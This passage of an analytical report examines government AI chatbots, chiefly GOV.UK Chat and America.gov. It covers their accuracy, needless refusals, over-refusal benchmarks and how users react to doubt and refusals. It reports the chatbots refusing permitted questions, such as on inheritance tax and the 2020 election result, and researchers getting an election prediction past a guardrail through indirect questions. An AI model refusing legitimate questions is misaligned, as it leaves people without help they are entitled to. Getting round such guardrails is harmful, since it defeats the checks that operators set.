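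In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. In the app pilot, it tested different answer speeds on 144 people and observed 12 others using the chatbot.

The most quoted satisfaction figures probably come from very few people. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses, so each would have a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. They are close to the results for the 2023 prototype, which nearly 70% of 157 respondents found useful and just under 65% found satisfactory. The chatbot had become much more accurate since the prototype, so satisfaction may be a poor measure of accuracy.

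GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics in the latest one. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and the experts passed an answer only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The models, the search and the checks all changed between the two benchmarks, and the questions probably did too, so the rise cannot be attributed to any single change.

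The answer rate for in-scope questions was 88%. For 1,000 such questions, the two figures imply the following results.

| Result | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 90% of 880 | 792 |
| Answer not fully accurate | 10% of 880 | 88 |
| No answer | 12% of 1,000 | 120 |

This assumes that the 90% applies to the answers given, which is not explicit in the published account. It cannot be the share of all in-scope questions answered accurately, because only 88% were answered. If the graders had counted every decline as accurate, there would be 780 accurate answers and 100 inaccurate ones, which is not very different.

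Many of the 88 answers are incomplete rather than false. The team reports that "inaccurate" answers often address only part of a question. The category could therefore include partial answers that state their limits, which is a sensible way to decline part of a question, along with answers that can mislead because they leave out the rule that matters without saying so.

The value of the service depends heavily on how many of the 88 mislead people. Suppose again that an accurate answer is worth 1, a misleading one −9 and no answer 0. If all 88 were misleading, they would exactly cancel out the benefit of the 792 accurate answers, since 88 × 9 = 792. If 22 were misleading and the other 66 were only useless, the service would have a net value of 594. The published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

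They also don't show whether the 120 declines were justified. If the chatbot would have answered these questions as accurately as the rest, 108 of the declines were needless and 12 prevented an inaccurate answer. If it would have got all 120 wrong, declining prevented 58% of its errors. Grading the chatbot's answers to a sample of the declined questions would show which case is closer to the truth.

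The answer rate leaves out questions that the team considers out of scope, and nobody outside government knows how many there are. In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of the 2,670 that people asked. If those were all the in-scope questions, about 44% of all questions received a substantive answer. If the team reviewed only a sample, the share was higher. Some of the out-of-scope questions would have been greetings or jokes, but others may have been requests for advice from people who needed help.

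During the two pilots, people tried to jailbreak the chatbot 508 times, about 2% of all questions, and the team reports that its guardrails stopped every attempt. That count can include only attempts that were detected. Stopping jailbreaks is also no evidence that the chatbot declines honest questions correctly.

### Answering without the facts

The independent tests focus on tax, one of the subjects people ask the chatbot about most. Besides the question about the gifted house, where the chatbot wrongly ruled out capital gains tax, LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The chatbot said no, which would be right if the pension were their only income. But the charge depends on total taxable income, so another £2,001 from savings or rent would take the person over the £35,000 threshold.

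The chatbot then suggested checking whether the person's income was above the threshold, and linked to the right page. LITRG is concerned that people will stop reading at "No". The chatbot could have avoided this without asking a question by opening with "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less", which is just as short and true for everyone.

According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, The Times reported a similar problem with childcare at the launch. Someone on £99,000 was about to receive £1,000 more, and the chatbot reportedly replied that they would still qualify for tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level. A parent loses the entitlement if they expect their adjusted net income, which can differ from their salary, to be over £100,000. The conclusion may have been correct, because the person would still qualify at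 exactly £100,000, but they would not have learned that one more pound, perhaps of savings interest, would end their entitlement.

Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told The Times that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers on tax and seemed to be offering advice, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports that The Times's examples also included capital gains tax.

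The clarifying questions added after the web pilot did not prevent these answers. The team describes them as a response to ambiguous questions, but the question about the heating payment is clear and only lacks a fact that the rule depends on. Checking questions against a list of the facts each rule requires would catch this kind of gap, which a model that looks for unclear wording will miss.

### Refusing when guidance exists

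GOV.UK Chat twice declined to answer when Ruby Flanagan of Which? asked about reducing inheritance tax. On her third attempt, it returned a message that its response had not met its content guidelines, because the response might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. The chatbot suggested rephrasing, so she asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and it still did not answer.

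The earlier refusals probably came from the router and the later one from the answer check. If so, the chatbot wrote an answer on the third attempt and then withheld it. Only the draft would show whether the check stopped a bad answer or a good one.

Either way, the chatbot could have helped by summarising GOV.UK's general guidance on inheritance tax, including the rules on gifts and on leaving money to charity. It could have made clear that its summary was not a recommendation. The Government Digital Service designed partial answers for questions that the guidance covers only in part, and they would suit this case too.

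Flanagan's refusals and the answer about the gifted house both seem to result from the chatbot judging questions by their wording. "How do I reduce my tax?" triggers a rule because it sounds like a request for advice, while the chatbot answers "Will I pay tax if I give my sister a house?" because it sounds like a request for a fact. Yet the second question depends more on the person's circumstances, and a wrong answer could leave them with a large tax bill. Both people needed the chatbot to be less strict about wording and more careful about missing facts.

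Flanagan also found omissions in an answer about tax on rental income. The chatbot gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the deadline for registering. But it did not explain that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction. It also did not mention Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that had applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000.

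When she asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot gave her a detailed and correct account of the thresholds and dates, so the guidance was evidently in the index. For the first question, the chatbot had either not retrieved it or not treated it as relevant, and a landlord who had never heard of the new system would not know to ask. More caution about uncertain answers would not correct this omission, because everything the chatbot told her was right.

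GOV.UK Chat handled some questions well. When LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other factors could still require a return, and explained how else HMRC collects the tax. It answered the question and set out the conditions, which it failed to do for the heating payment.

These tests can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. The testers chose the questions, published only a few of the replies and gave no error rates. LITRG did find lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, but its sample was much smaller. Both findings could be right. For example, if a third of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 90%.

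### The government's position

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology disputed Neidle's criticism, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context" and said the government had tested it almost to destruction, according to Public Sector Network.

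Murray's comparison could be true. Canada's tax helpline did so badly in the auditors' test calls that a chatbot with 90% accuracy would easily beat it. But to support the claim in Britain, researchers would need to grade British advisers and the chatbot on the same questions. An adviser can also ask about other income before answering, so a fair test would grade the whole conversation. The Government Digital Service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government, but it does not give their scores.

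The government also relies on users to check the chatbot's answers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describes the chatbot as experimental, warns that it can confidently present false information and asks people to use the links supplied with each answer. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "instant, clear and reliable answers" but mentioned neither the warning nor the accuracy figure, so people who have read only the release will have less reason to check.

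Tests of the warnings gave mixed results. Before the web pilot, the team redesigned the chatbot's introduction, partly to correct some users' misplaced trust in the GOV.UK name, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The share of participants who understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate rose sharply after the redesign but was still just under 80%.

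The press release suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, and it includes a promise to keep helplines for those who need them. The chatbot cannot yet transfer anyone to an adviser. Some pilot users wanted to speak to someone with access to their records, and the team is working on a way to transfer people to departments within the same conversation.

### Monitoring and public records

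Automated tools check the live service for possible safety and quality problems and flag them for people to review. The software that checks for unintended responses sends alerts to the team, according to the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-monitoring*, but its code is private. Departments can test the chatbot through a separate web interface, and the team can observe how people use it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat*.

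Monitoring tools can easily flag an offensive reply or a sudden rise in refusals. The answer about the heating payment is harder to detect because it is polite, cites the right page and is correct for some people. To find such answers, a reviewer has to know which fact is missing. It is unclear from the public descriptions how many replies the team reviews, or whether it checks declined questions as well as answers.

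By mid-May, people had asked 15,000 questions. If only half were in scope, about 660 would have received an answer that was not fully accurate, based on the rates found in testing.

The government publishes more about GOV.UK Chat than companies usually reveal about their chatbots, but it withholds the parts that determine when the chatbot declines. The main code is open. According to the Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the instructions to the models and some settings remain private because tests showed that they would give a significant advantage to anyone trying to make the system misbehave. The exact rules of the answer check are also private. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from working out why the chatbot refused a question about inheritance tax.

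The team could publish how many questions each check stops, and what share of those it stopped needlessly, without helping an attacker. It could also publish accuracy by subject, which would show whether the chatbot is as weak on tax as LITRG suspects. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd's March 2026 reply to a House of Lords question about how well the chatbot performs. She said that user testing and "independent evaluation" assess its effectiveness, but she gave no accuracy figures and did not name the evaluator.

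The transparency record is also out of date. It still describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, who would then lose access, and it lists Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The team designed the system to allow a switch to newer models, but the record does not show whether they have made one. The 90% accuracy figure applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and checks, so the public cannot tell whether it still applies to the service they are using.

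The latest official account, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (19 August 2026), still calls the chatbot experimental and gives no new figures for accuracy, answer rate or usage. The team's next priority was to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. In March the team had planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

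## Refusals that fail the public

A department can reduce the number of wrong answers its chatbot gives by making it decline more often. But the chatbot may then refuse questions it could have answered well, refuse some groups of people more than others, or refuse questions whose answers would embarrass the government. The department cannot detect these faults from the overall abstention rate.

### Harmless questions that sound harmful

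Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some models also refuse harmless questions that use similar words. Researchers check for this fault with over-refusal tests, which pair a harmless question with a harmful lookalike. Similar pairs could be written for a public service.

| Harmless question | Harmful lookalike |
|---|---|
| What happens if I forgot to declare savings on my benefits claim? | How do I keep my savings off my benefits claim? |
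| Can I pay my cleaner in cash? | How do I pay my cleaner in cash without HMRC finding out? |
| Can I travel on a passport in my maiden name? | How do I travel on my sister's passport? |

A model passes a pair only if it answers the first question and refuses the second. Testers need both questions because a model that answers everything would pass a test made up only of harmless ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. One harmless question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions under its standard instructions and 14% without them, so the instructions caused many of these refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 80,000 harmless prompts written by a language model. Models that refused more of its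 harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Those results describe models that developers have since replaced. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, has newer evidence on ordinary civic questions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put questions about voting in ten American states to six chatbot models in June 2026, with web search turned on. They collected 2,400 responses, half in English and half in Spanish. Three-quarters of the questions were ones a voter might ask about registration, identification or postal ballots, and the rest contained false or misleading claims.

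Of the 900 English responses to ordinary voter questions, 71% were accurate and complete, and 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. These figures add up to 100%, so allowing for rounding, the models declined to answer at most about nine times. However, the team tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards that companies add to their public apps.

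If the underlying models rarely refuse such questions, a department that sees many needless refusals should look first at its own instructions and guardrails. For example, the answer check in GOV.UK Chat probably caused one of the inheritance-tax refusals that Which? found. An over-refusal test therefore has to cover the finished service, because testing the model alone would miss refusals that the department introduced.

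### Who gets refused

A service can have a low overall refusal rate and still turn away one group far more often than another. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by adding different short user biographies to the same questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

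The study measured both refusals and accuracy, and accuracy also fell for less educated users. The models it tested are now old, and few people give a biography before asking about a benefit. But citizens' questions often include such details because the rules depend on them. Someone asking about a spouse's visa has to mention a nationality, and may write in imperfect English. New York's auditors saw a related problem with the MyCity chatbot, which answered a question about a five-year-old when it was phrased one way but not another.

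The ISD study's published comparison of languages covers only accuracy. The coding scheme used by de la Fuente and colleagues has a category for declining, but the main findings report no refusal rate for either language.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
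| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | More than 20 |

Across all six models, 55% of Spanish responses were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Outdated and inaccurate responses rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Most of the remaining gap came from answers that had the main fact right but left out a condition or a step the voter needed. The team ran each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but every model did worse in Spanish. Seven analysts graded the responses and re-examined 300 whose grades differed widely between the two languages.

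When a service is less accurate in one language than another, limiting its errors can lead it to refuse more questions in that language. Suppose a department allows outdated or inaccurate information in at most 5% of its answers in each language. With error rates of 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, it would have to decline at least 7.4% of English questions and 13.7% of Spanish ones. Even if it declined only questions it would have got wrong, Spanish speakers would get no answer almost twice as often.

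The department could avoid this by applying the limit to all questions together, but Spanish speakers might then receive more of the wrong answers. Neither choice is fair to them, and a different threshold cannot solve the problem because the model has learned less, or retrieves less, in Spanish. Better Spanish source pages might help. Until the answers improve, the department should at least make sure the fallback works in Spanish, since Spanish speakers will need it more.

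Other differences between users affect what an answer contains. Fortune (2025) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models' answers about an election shifted, to varying degrees, when users gave details such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". That finding does not show that either group received more refusals.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to give Americans one place to ask about federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government property and purchasing, runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

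Reporters quickly found that official sources contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot told the Associated Press that federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. The chatbot also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. When reporters asked about a third term for Trump, it cited the constitutional rule that nobody may be elected president more than twice.

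Some of these answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot began saying it could not answer "political questions", and gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. That morning, the chatbot had also used official data to show that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. By the afternoon it refused the question, and by the evening it was answering questions of this kind again, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*.

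The chatbot was just as inconsistent the next day. At about 9:15 in the morning, it refused to tell a reporter who won in 2020, replying, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas asked and got the answer, Joe Biden. In Florida, the response seemed to depend on how a reporter worded the question. By the time *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) came out that afternoon, the first reporter was getting answers again.

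Nobody outside the government has established the reason for the change. Legum called it censorship. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails.

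There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that a factual question on a charged subject may be close to what a model treats as too political, so chance decides whether the model answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so it can show an old reply after its settings change. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted.

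Chance alone is a poor explanation for the first day, because several different questions began to produce refusals at about the same time. A change to the instructions seems more likely, though it need not have had a partisan purpose. A team that saw its new benefits chatbot in the headlines for discussing elections might well have told it to avoid politics. The refusals also do not match a simple attempt to protect the president, because on 30 September the chatbot refused to discuss the 2020 election but still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

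Matched questions would provide better evidence of political bias. A tester could ask who won the presidential election in 2016 and who won in 2020, or whether Bill Clinton was impeached and whether Trump was, and repeat each question many times. If the chatbot refused both questions in a pair equally often, its rule would be too broad but even-handed. If it refused mainly when the official record embarrassed the current government, that would point to bias, intended or not.

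Whatever the cause, these refusals were needless. The chatbot had already shown that it could answer from official sources, and the result of a past election is a matter of record. A department has good reason to forbid its chatbot to recommend a party or defend a policy, but a filter that treats grocery prices as political could also block a question about whether a new executive order changes someone's student loan. Such mistakes will matter more from 2027, when the government plans to let people apply through the site for services such as Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people.

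### Blocking elections as a topic

Several companies had already chosen to avoid questions about elections. In 2024, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots would not tell users who had won the 2020 presidential election, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* (2024). The Verge considered avoiding such questions a plausible precaution because chatbots could make up answers even about basic voting information.

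Some blocks came with a referral to another source. After Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, gave out false election information, five American secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many states, sent the company an open letter asking it to direct voters to a non-partisan information site, as ChatGPT did. Taipei Times (2024) reports that Grok began directing people to the government's vote.gov instead.

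The case for blocking answers is strongest for questions about voting procedures. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer cannot fix that after election day, and the official site is free and easy to find. Models still give wrong answers about voting. In the ISD study, Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November, a day late. The answers that ISD classed as incomplete could also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

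The rule for comparing a chatbot with its fallback gives a rough test. Suppose the official site is right 99% of the time, a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and having to look elsewhere does half as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold for answering is then 0.99 − 0.5/10 = 0.94. A block stops every question on the topic, so the relevant accuracy is a model's average. GPT-5.5 is the most accurate model, but its 89% is below the threshold, so sending every voter to the official site would be better than letting any of the models answer.

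That conclusion depends on voters following the link. If half of them gave up, and going without an answer did twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold would fall to 0.82. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash should then answer in English, while the other four models should still refer people elsewhere. In Spanish, only GPT-5.5 would reach the threshold, and barely. All the models would probably do better nationally, because ISD chose the ten states partly for their recent rule changes and disputes.

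The case for blocking a question is much weaker when the question contains a false claim about an election. All six models usually refuted such claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark gave an ambiguous reply to 22% and Gemini to 18%. A language model graded these replies, and people checked only 5% of them. Still, blocking these questions would mostly prevent corrections and leave people with the false belief.

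Blocks are also easy to get around by asking indirectly. Fortune describes researchers who ran into what appeared to be a guardrail against predicting the winner of an election. They still got a prediction by asking a series of questions about exit polls and working out which candidate's voters the models treated as more representative of all voters.

### What parties stand for

Voters also ask what parties would do, and official election sites seldom tell them. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested whether models could answer such questions from supplied text. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash parties' own explanations of their positions before the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, and asked where each party stood. They then removed the relevant passage, made it vague, surrounded it with irrelevant text, replaced it with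 an opposing party's position or added a contradictory passage.

Three smaller models judged whether each reply represented the text faithfully, avoided taking sides and was as certain as the evidence allowed. In the German test, the tested models averaged 97% when the evidence was clear. Irrelevant text and swapped positions barely lowered the score. It fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when passages contradicted each other. These scores are the share of checks passed, not accuracy rates, and no human verified the judges' work.

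When the German passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer, although its instructions did not restrict it to the supplied text. Claude and Qwen almost always acknowledged that the passage was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position, so declining would have withheld mostly correct information. But the models had probably learned about these elections in training, and answering from memory would be more dangerous after a party had changed its policy.

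The models' performance varied by party. When the passage was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a German left-wing party, than on the other parties, and it was especially likely to answer questions about Die Linke from memory. It was therefore more likely to decline properly when voters asked about another party. This difference depends on the subject of the question, so a service could have it even if it treated every user identically.

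A complete block would treat all parties the same, but it would also withhold the answers that models give well, which in this test were those with clear evidence. A narrower rule would let the service describe a party's position when it has the party's own text, and decline when that text is missing, vague or contradictory. GPT-5.4 did decline when the text was missing, but Peters and colleagues found that models often failed to flag vague or contradictory text, so a service would need a separate check for those cases.

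### Alternatives to a block

Companies have begun to supply voting information instead of avoiding it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now answers American voters' questions with data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules and voting locations with state and local officials. The answers link to official sources. VIOLETS, a chatbot built at the University of Maryland, draws its answers only from the websites of the state election board and one county election board.

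The links that models give also need testing. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers 899 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI to voters' questions, collected in two rounds between September 2025 and February 2026. It reports that the platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. ChatGPT's new data source went live after the responses were collected, so the rate may have improved.

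An experiment could settle much of the argument over blocks. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or a traditional digital guide before the November 2024 vote. A similar trial could compare a chatbot that answers with one that only provides a link, and measure how many people end up with the right deadline. It would also show how many people give up after a refusal, which matters a great deal when choosing between answering and blocking.

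### Checks a service can run

A department can look for unfair refusals by measuring the refusal rate for each topic and user group. Live logs can be used to compare topics and languages, but they usually don't include users' education or nationality, and collecting those details would create a privacy problem. Testers can instead ask the same question in standard English, imperfect English and Spanish, or change the nationality mentioned in it when the same rule applies to all the nationalities tested. Any consistent difference in refusals then comes from the change in wording or nationality.

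Small tests will miss important differences. A tester needs about 430 separate questions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a service refuses one group 10% of the time and another 5%. Fewer may be enough when both groups ask matched questions. Testers should also repeat each question, because one attempt can mislead, as happened with America.gov. If a chatbot randomly refuses a question 20% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the problem, while ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one refusal.

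The department should then read a sample of refusals in any topic or group with a high refusal rate, and grade the answers the service withheld. The rate may be high for a good reason, such as a gap in the guidance or many requests for personal advice.

A published list of excluded topics would let the public judge the department's choices. It should be specific enough to test. "Politics" could cover anything from a party's manifesto to the price of groceries, whereas "recommending a candidate" and "predicting an election result" are clear. Each entry needs a reason, a date and the name of the body that approved it. A list of subjects would reveal much less to attackers than the detailed rules that GOV.UK Chat's team keeps private. If America.gov had published such a list, with a record of changes, reporters could have checked whether someone had added the 2020 election on the day of the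 launch.

The service should also give a reason for each refusal, both in the reply and in the logs. The software should record which check stopped the question, because a model asked to explain its own refusal may invent a plausible reason. A refusal because "the guidance does not cover this" needs a different fix from one because "this service does not discuss elections", and a person who asks about a student loan and gets the message about elections has grounds to complain.

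## Telling people that the service cannot answer

People may trust a chatbot that is not trustworthy. A trustworthy chatbot is usually right when it answers, and declines when it has no good basis for an answer. More trust in a chatbot helps people only if the chatbot deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls the aim of having more trust misconceived.

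A service that never declines can gain trust without deserving it, because people notice refusals more easily than errors. A refusal disappoints people immediately, but they may not discover for months that an answer about a grant was wrong. If a department judges its chatbot by ratings given at the end of each conversation, refusals will lower the score, but errors that people haven't yet noticed will not.

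Trust also differs from reliance. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour of following the system's advice. Someone may distrust a chatbot and follow its advice anyway because the helpline is closed.

### Doubt inside the answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are more careful when an AI expresses doubt. The study gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. One of these three groups saw answers that never expressed doubt. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but".

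In the "I'm not sure" group, agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
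|---|---|---|
| Plain answer from an AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain answer from an AI that sometimes expressed doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer beginning "I'm not sure, but" | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Expressing doubt about the AI's answers protected many people from wrong answers and did little harm when the AI was right. It may also have made people more careful with answers the same system gave without expressing doubt. But when the AI was wrong, people did best if they never saw its answer.

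In this experiment, the group without AI most closely resembles people using a service that declines to answer. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, people who see an answer that expresses doubt are correct 0.892*p* + 0.520(1 − *p*) of the time, and people who see no answer are correct 0.779*p* + 0.647(1 − *p*) of the time. The answer that expresses doubt is better than no answer when *p* is above about 0.53. If the AI never expresses doubt, its answer is better than no answer only when *p* is above about 0.75. A service that expresses doubt honestly can therefore be justified in answering some questions that it should otherwise decline.

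The exact thresholds would not carry over to a benefits service. They are based on eight questions, and the people in the group without AI had not been turned away by a chatbot. Those people were also in a paid study and searched the internet for about 93% of the questions, while some members of the public would give up.

Expressing doubt also made participants less willing to use the system in future. Willingness was 2.91 on a five-point scale in the "I'm not sure" group, compared with 3.25, although beliefs about the system's trustworthiness barely changed.

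The effect of expressing doubt depends on the rest of the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Even so, 4% is far lower than the figure in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants agreed with 73% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, but". Those answers went on to give details and links, which may have outweighed the opening words.

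### What people think a model knows

Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, but a service should express doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up. They asked 301 Americans to read a model's explanation of its answer and then estimate the chance that the answer was right.

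The researchers then measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

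However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had only the model's reply and their limited knowledge, so knowing that a reply was doubtful did not help them find a better answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could search elsewhere, and their answers did improve. A chatbot that expresses doubt therefore needs to give the person somewhere to check its reply.

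People were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Yet they separated right from wrong answers no better with long explanations (0.54) than with none (0.57). This is another reason to worry about the 5 to 17 extra claims that models in CitizenQuery-UK added to each answer.

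A short answer with a link to the exact source passage is probably safer than a long one with an explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice errors by chatbots that speak for an organisation. It reports that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's answer when they had a model's explanation of it than when they had only the source document.

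### How people react to a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested outright refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions each, with prewritten replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between right and wrong answers. Some groups saw only "I am unable to answer that question", while others also learned that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

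People were most satisfied with right answers (about 3.8 out of 5 on average, inferred from the reported differences), then wrong answers (3.0), then refusals (1.4). They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, at about 3.1 compared with 3.9. But 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so many of them probably did not realise that those answers were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, but not that they would prefer an answer they know to be false.

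Giving a reason for refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance.

Refusals did not lower people's opinion of the system as a whole, which was about the same in all five groups. Average satisfaction across the 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained refusals than with none (3.21 compared with 3.38). The low scores for the two refusals themselves (1.91) are enough to account for the difference, so there is no sign that the refusals made people like the other answers less.

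Refusals also did not make people trust the other answers more. Participants rated the answers as no more accurate when the system sometimes refused, even though admitting ignorance could suggest that a chatbot is reliable when it does answer. A department that has made its service more selective will have to show the public this in another way, such as by publishing its error rate.

Participants with a strong need for definite answers disliked refusals more than other participants did. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a department that removed refusals because of their ratings would leave them less protected from wrong answers.

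In this experiment nobody had to act on an answer, and no refusal offered a link or any other help. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 experiment in which people found it less frustrating when the model explained what it could not provide and offered to discuss something related. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five replies, from direct refusal to full compliance, including one that gives only general information. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, people view direct refusals more negatively than replies that offer safe general information. This research mostly concerns requests that models refuse as unsafe or inappropriate, so it is only indirect evidence about a benefits service that lacks the right page.

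### Standing warnings and specific ones

A warning that appears beside every answer can't help a person tell which answers are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

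Standing warnings sometimes help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw a fixed disclaimer with the advice, some saw the advice with its most uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that only implied the answer.

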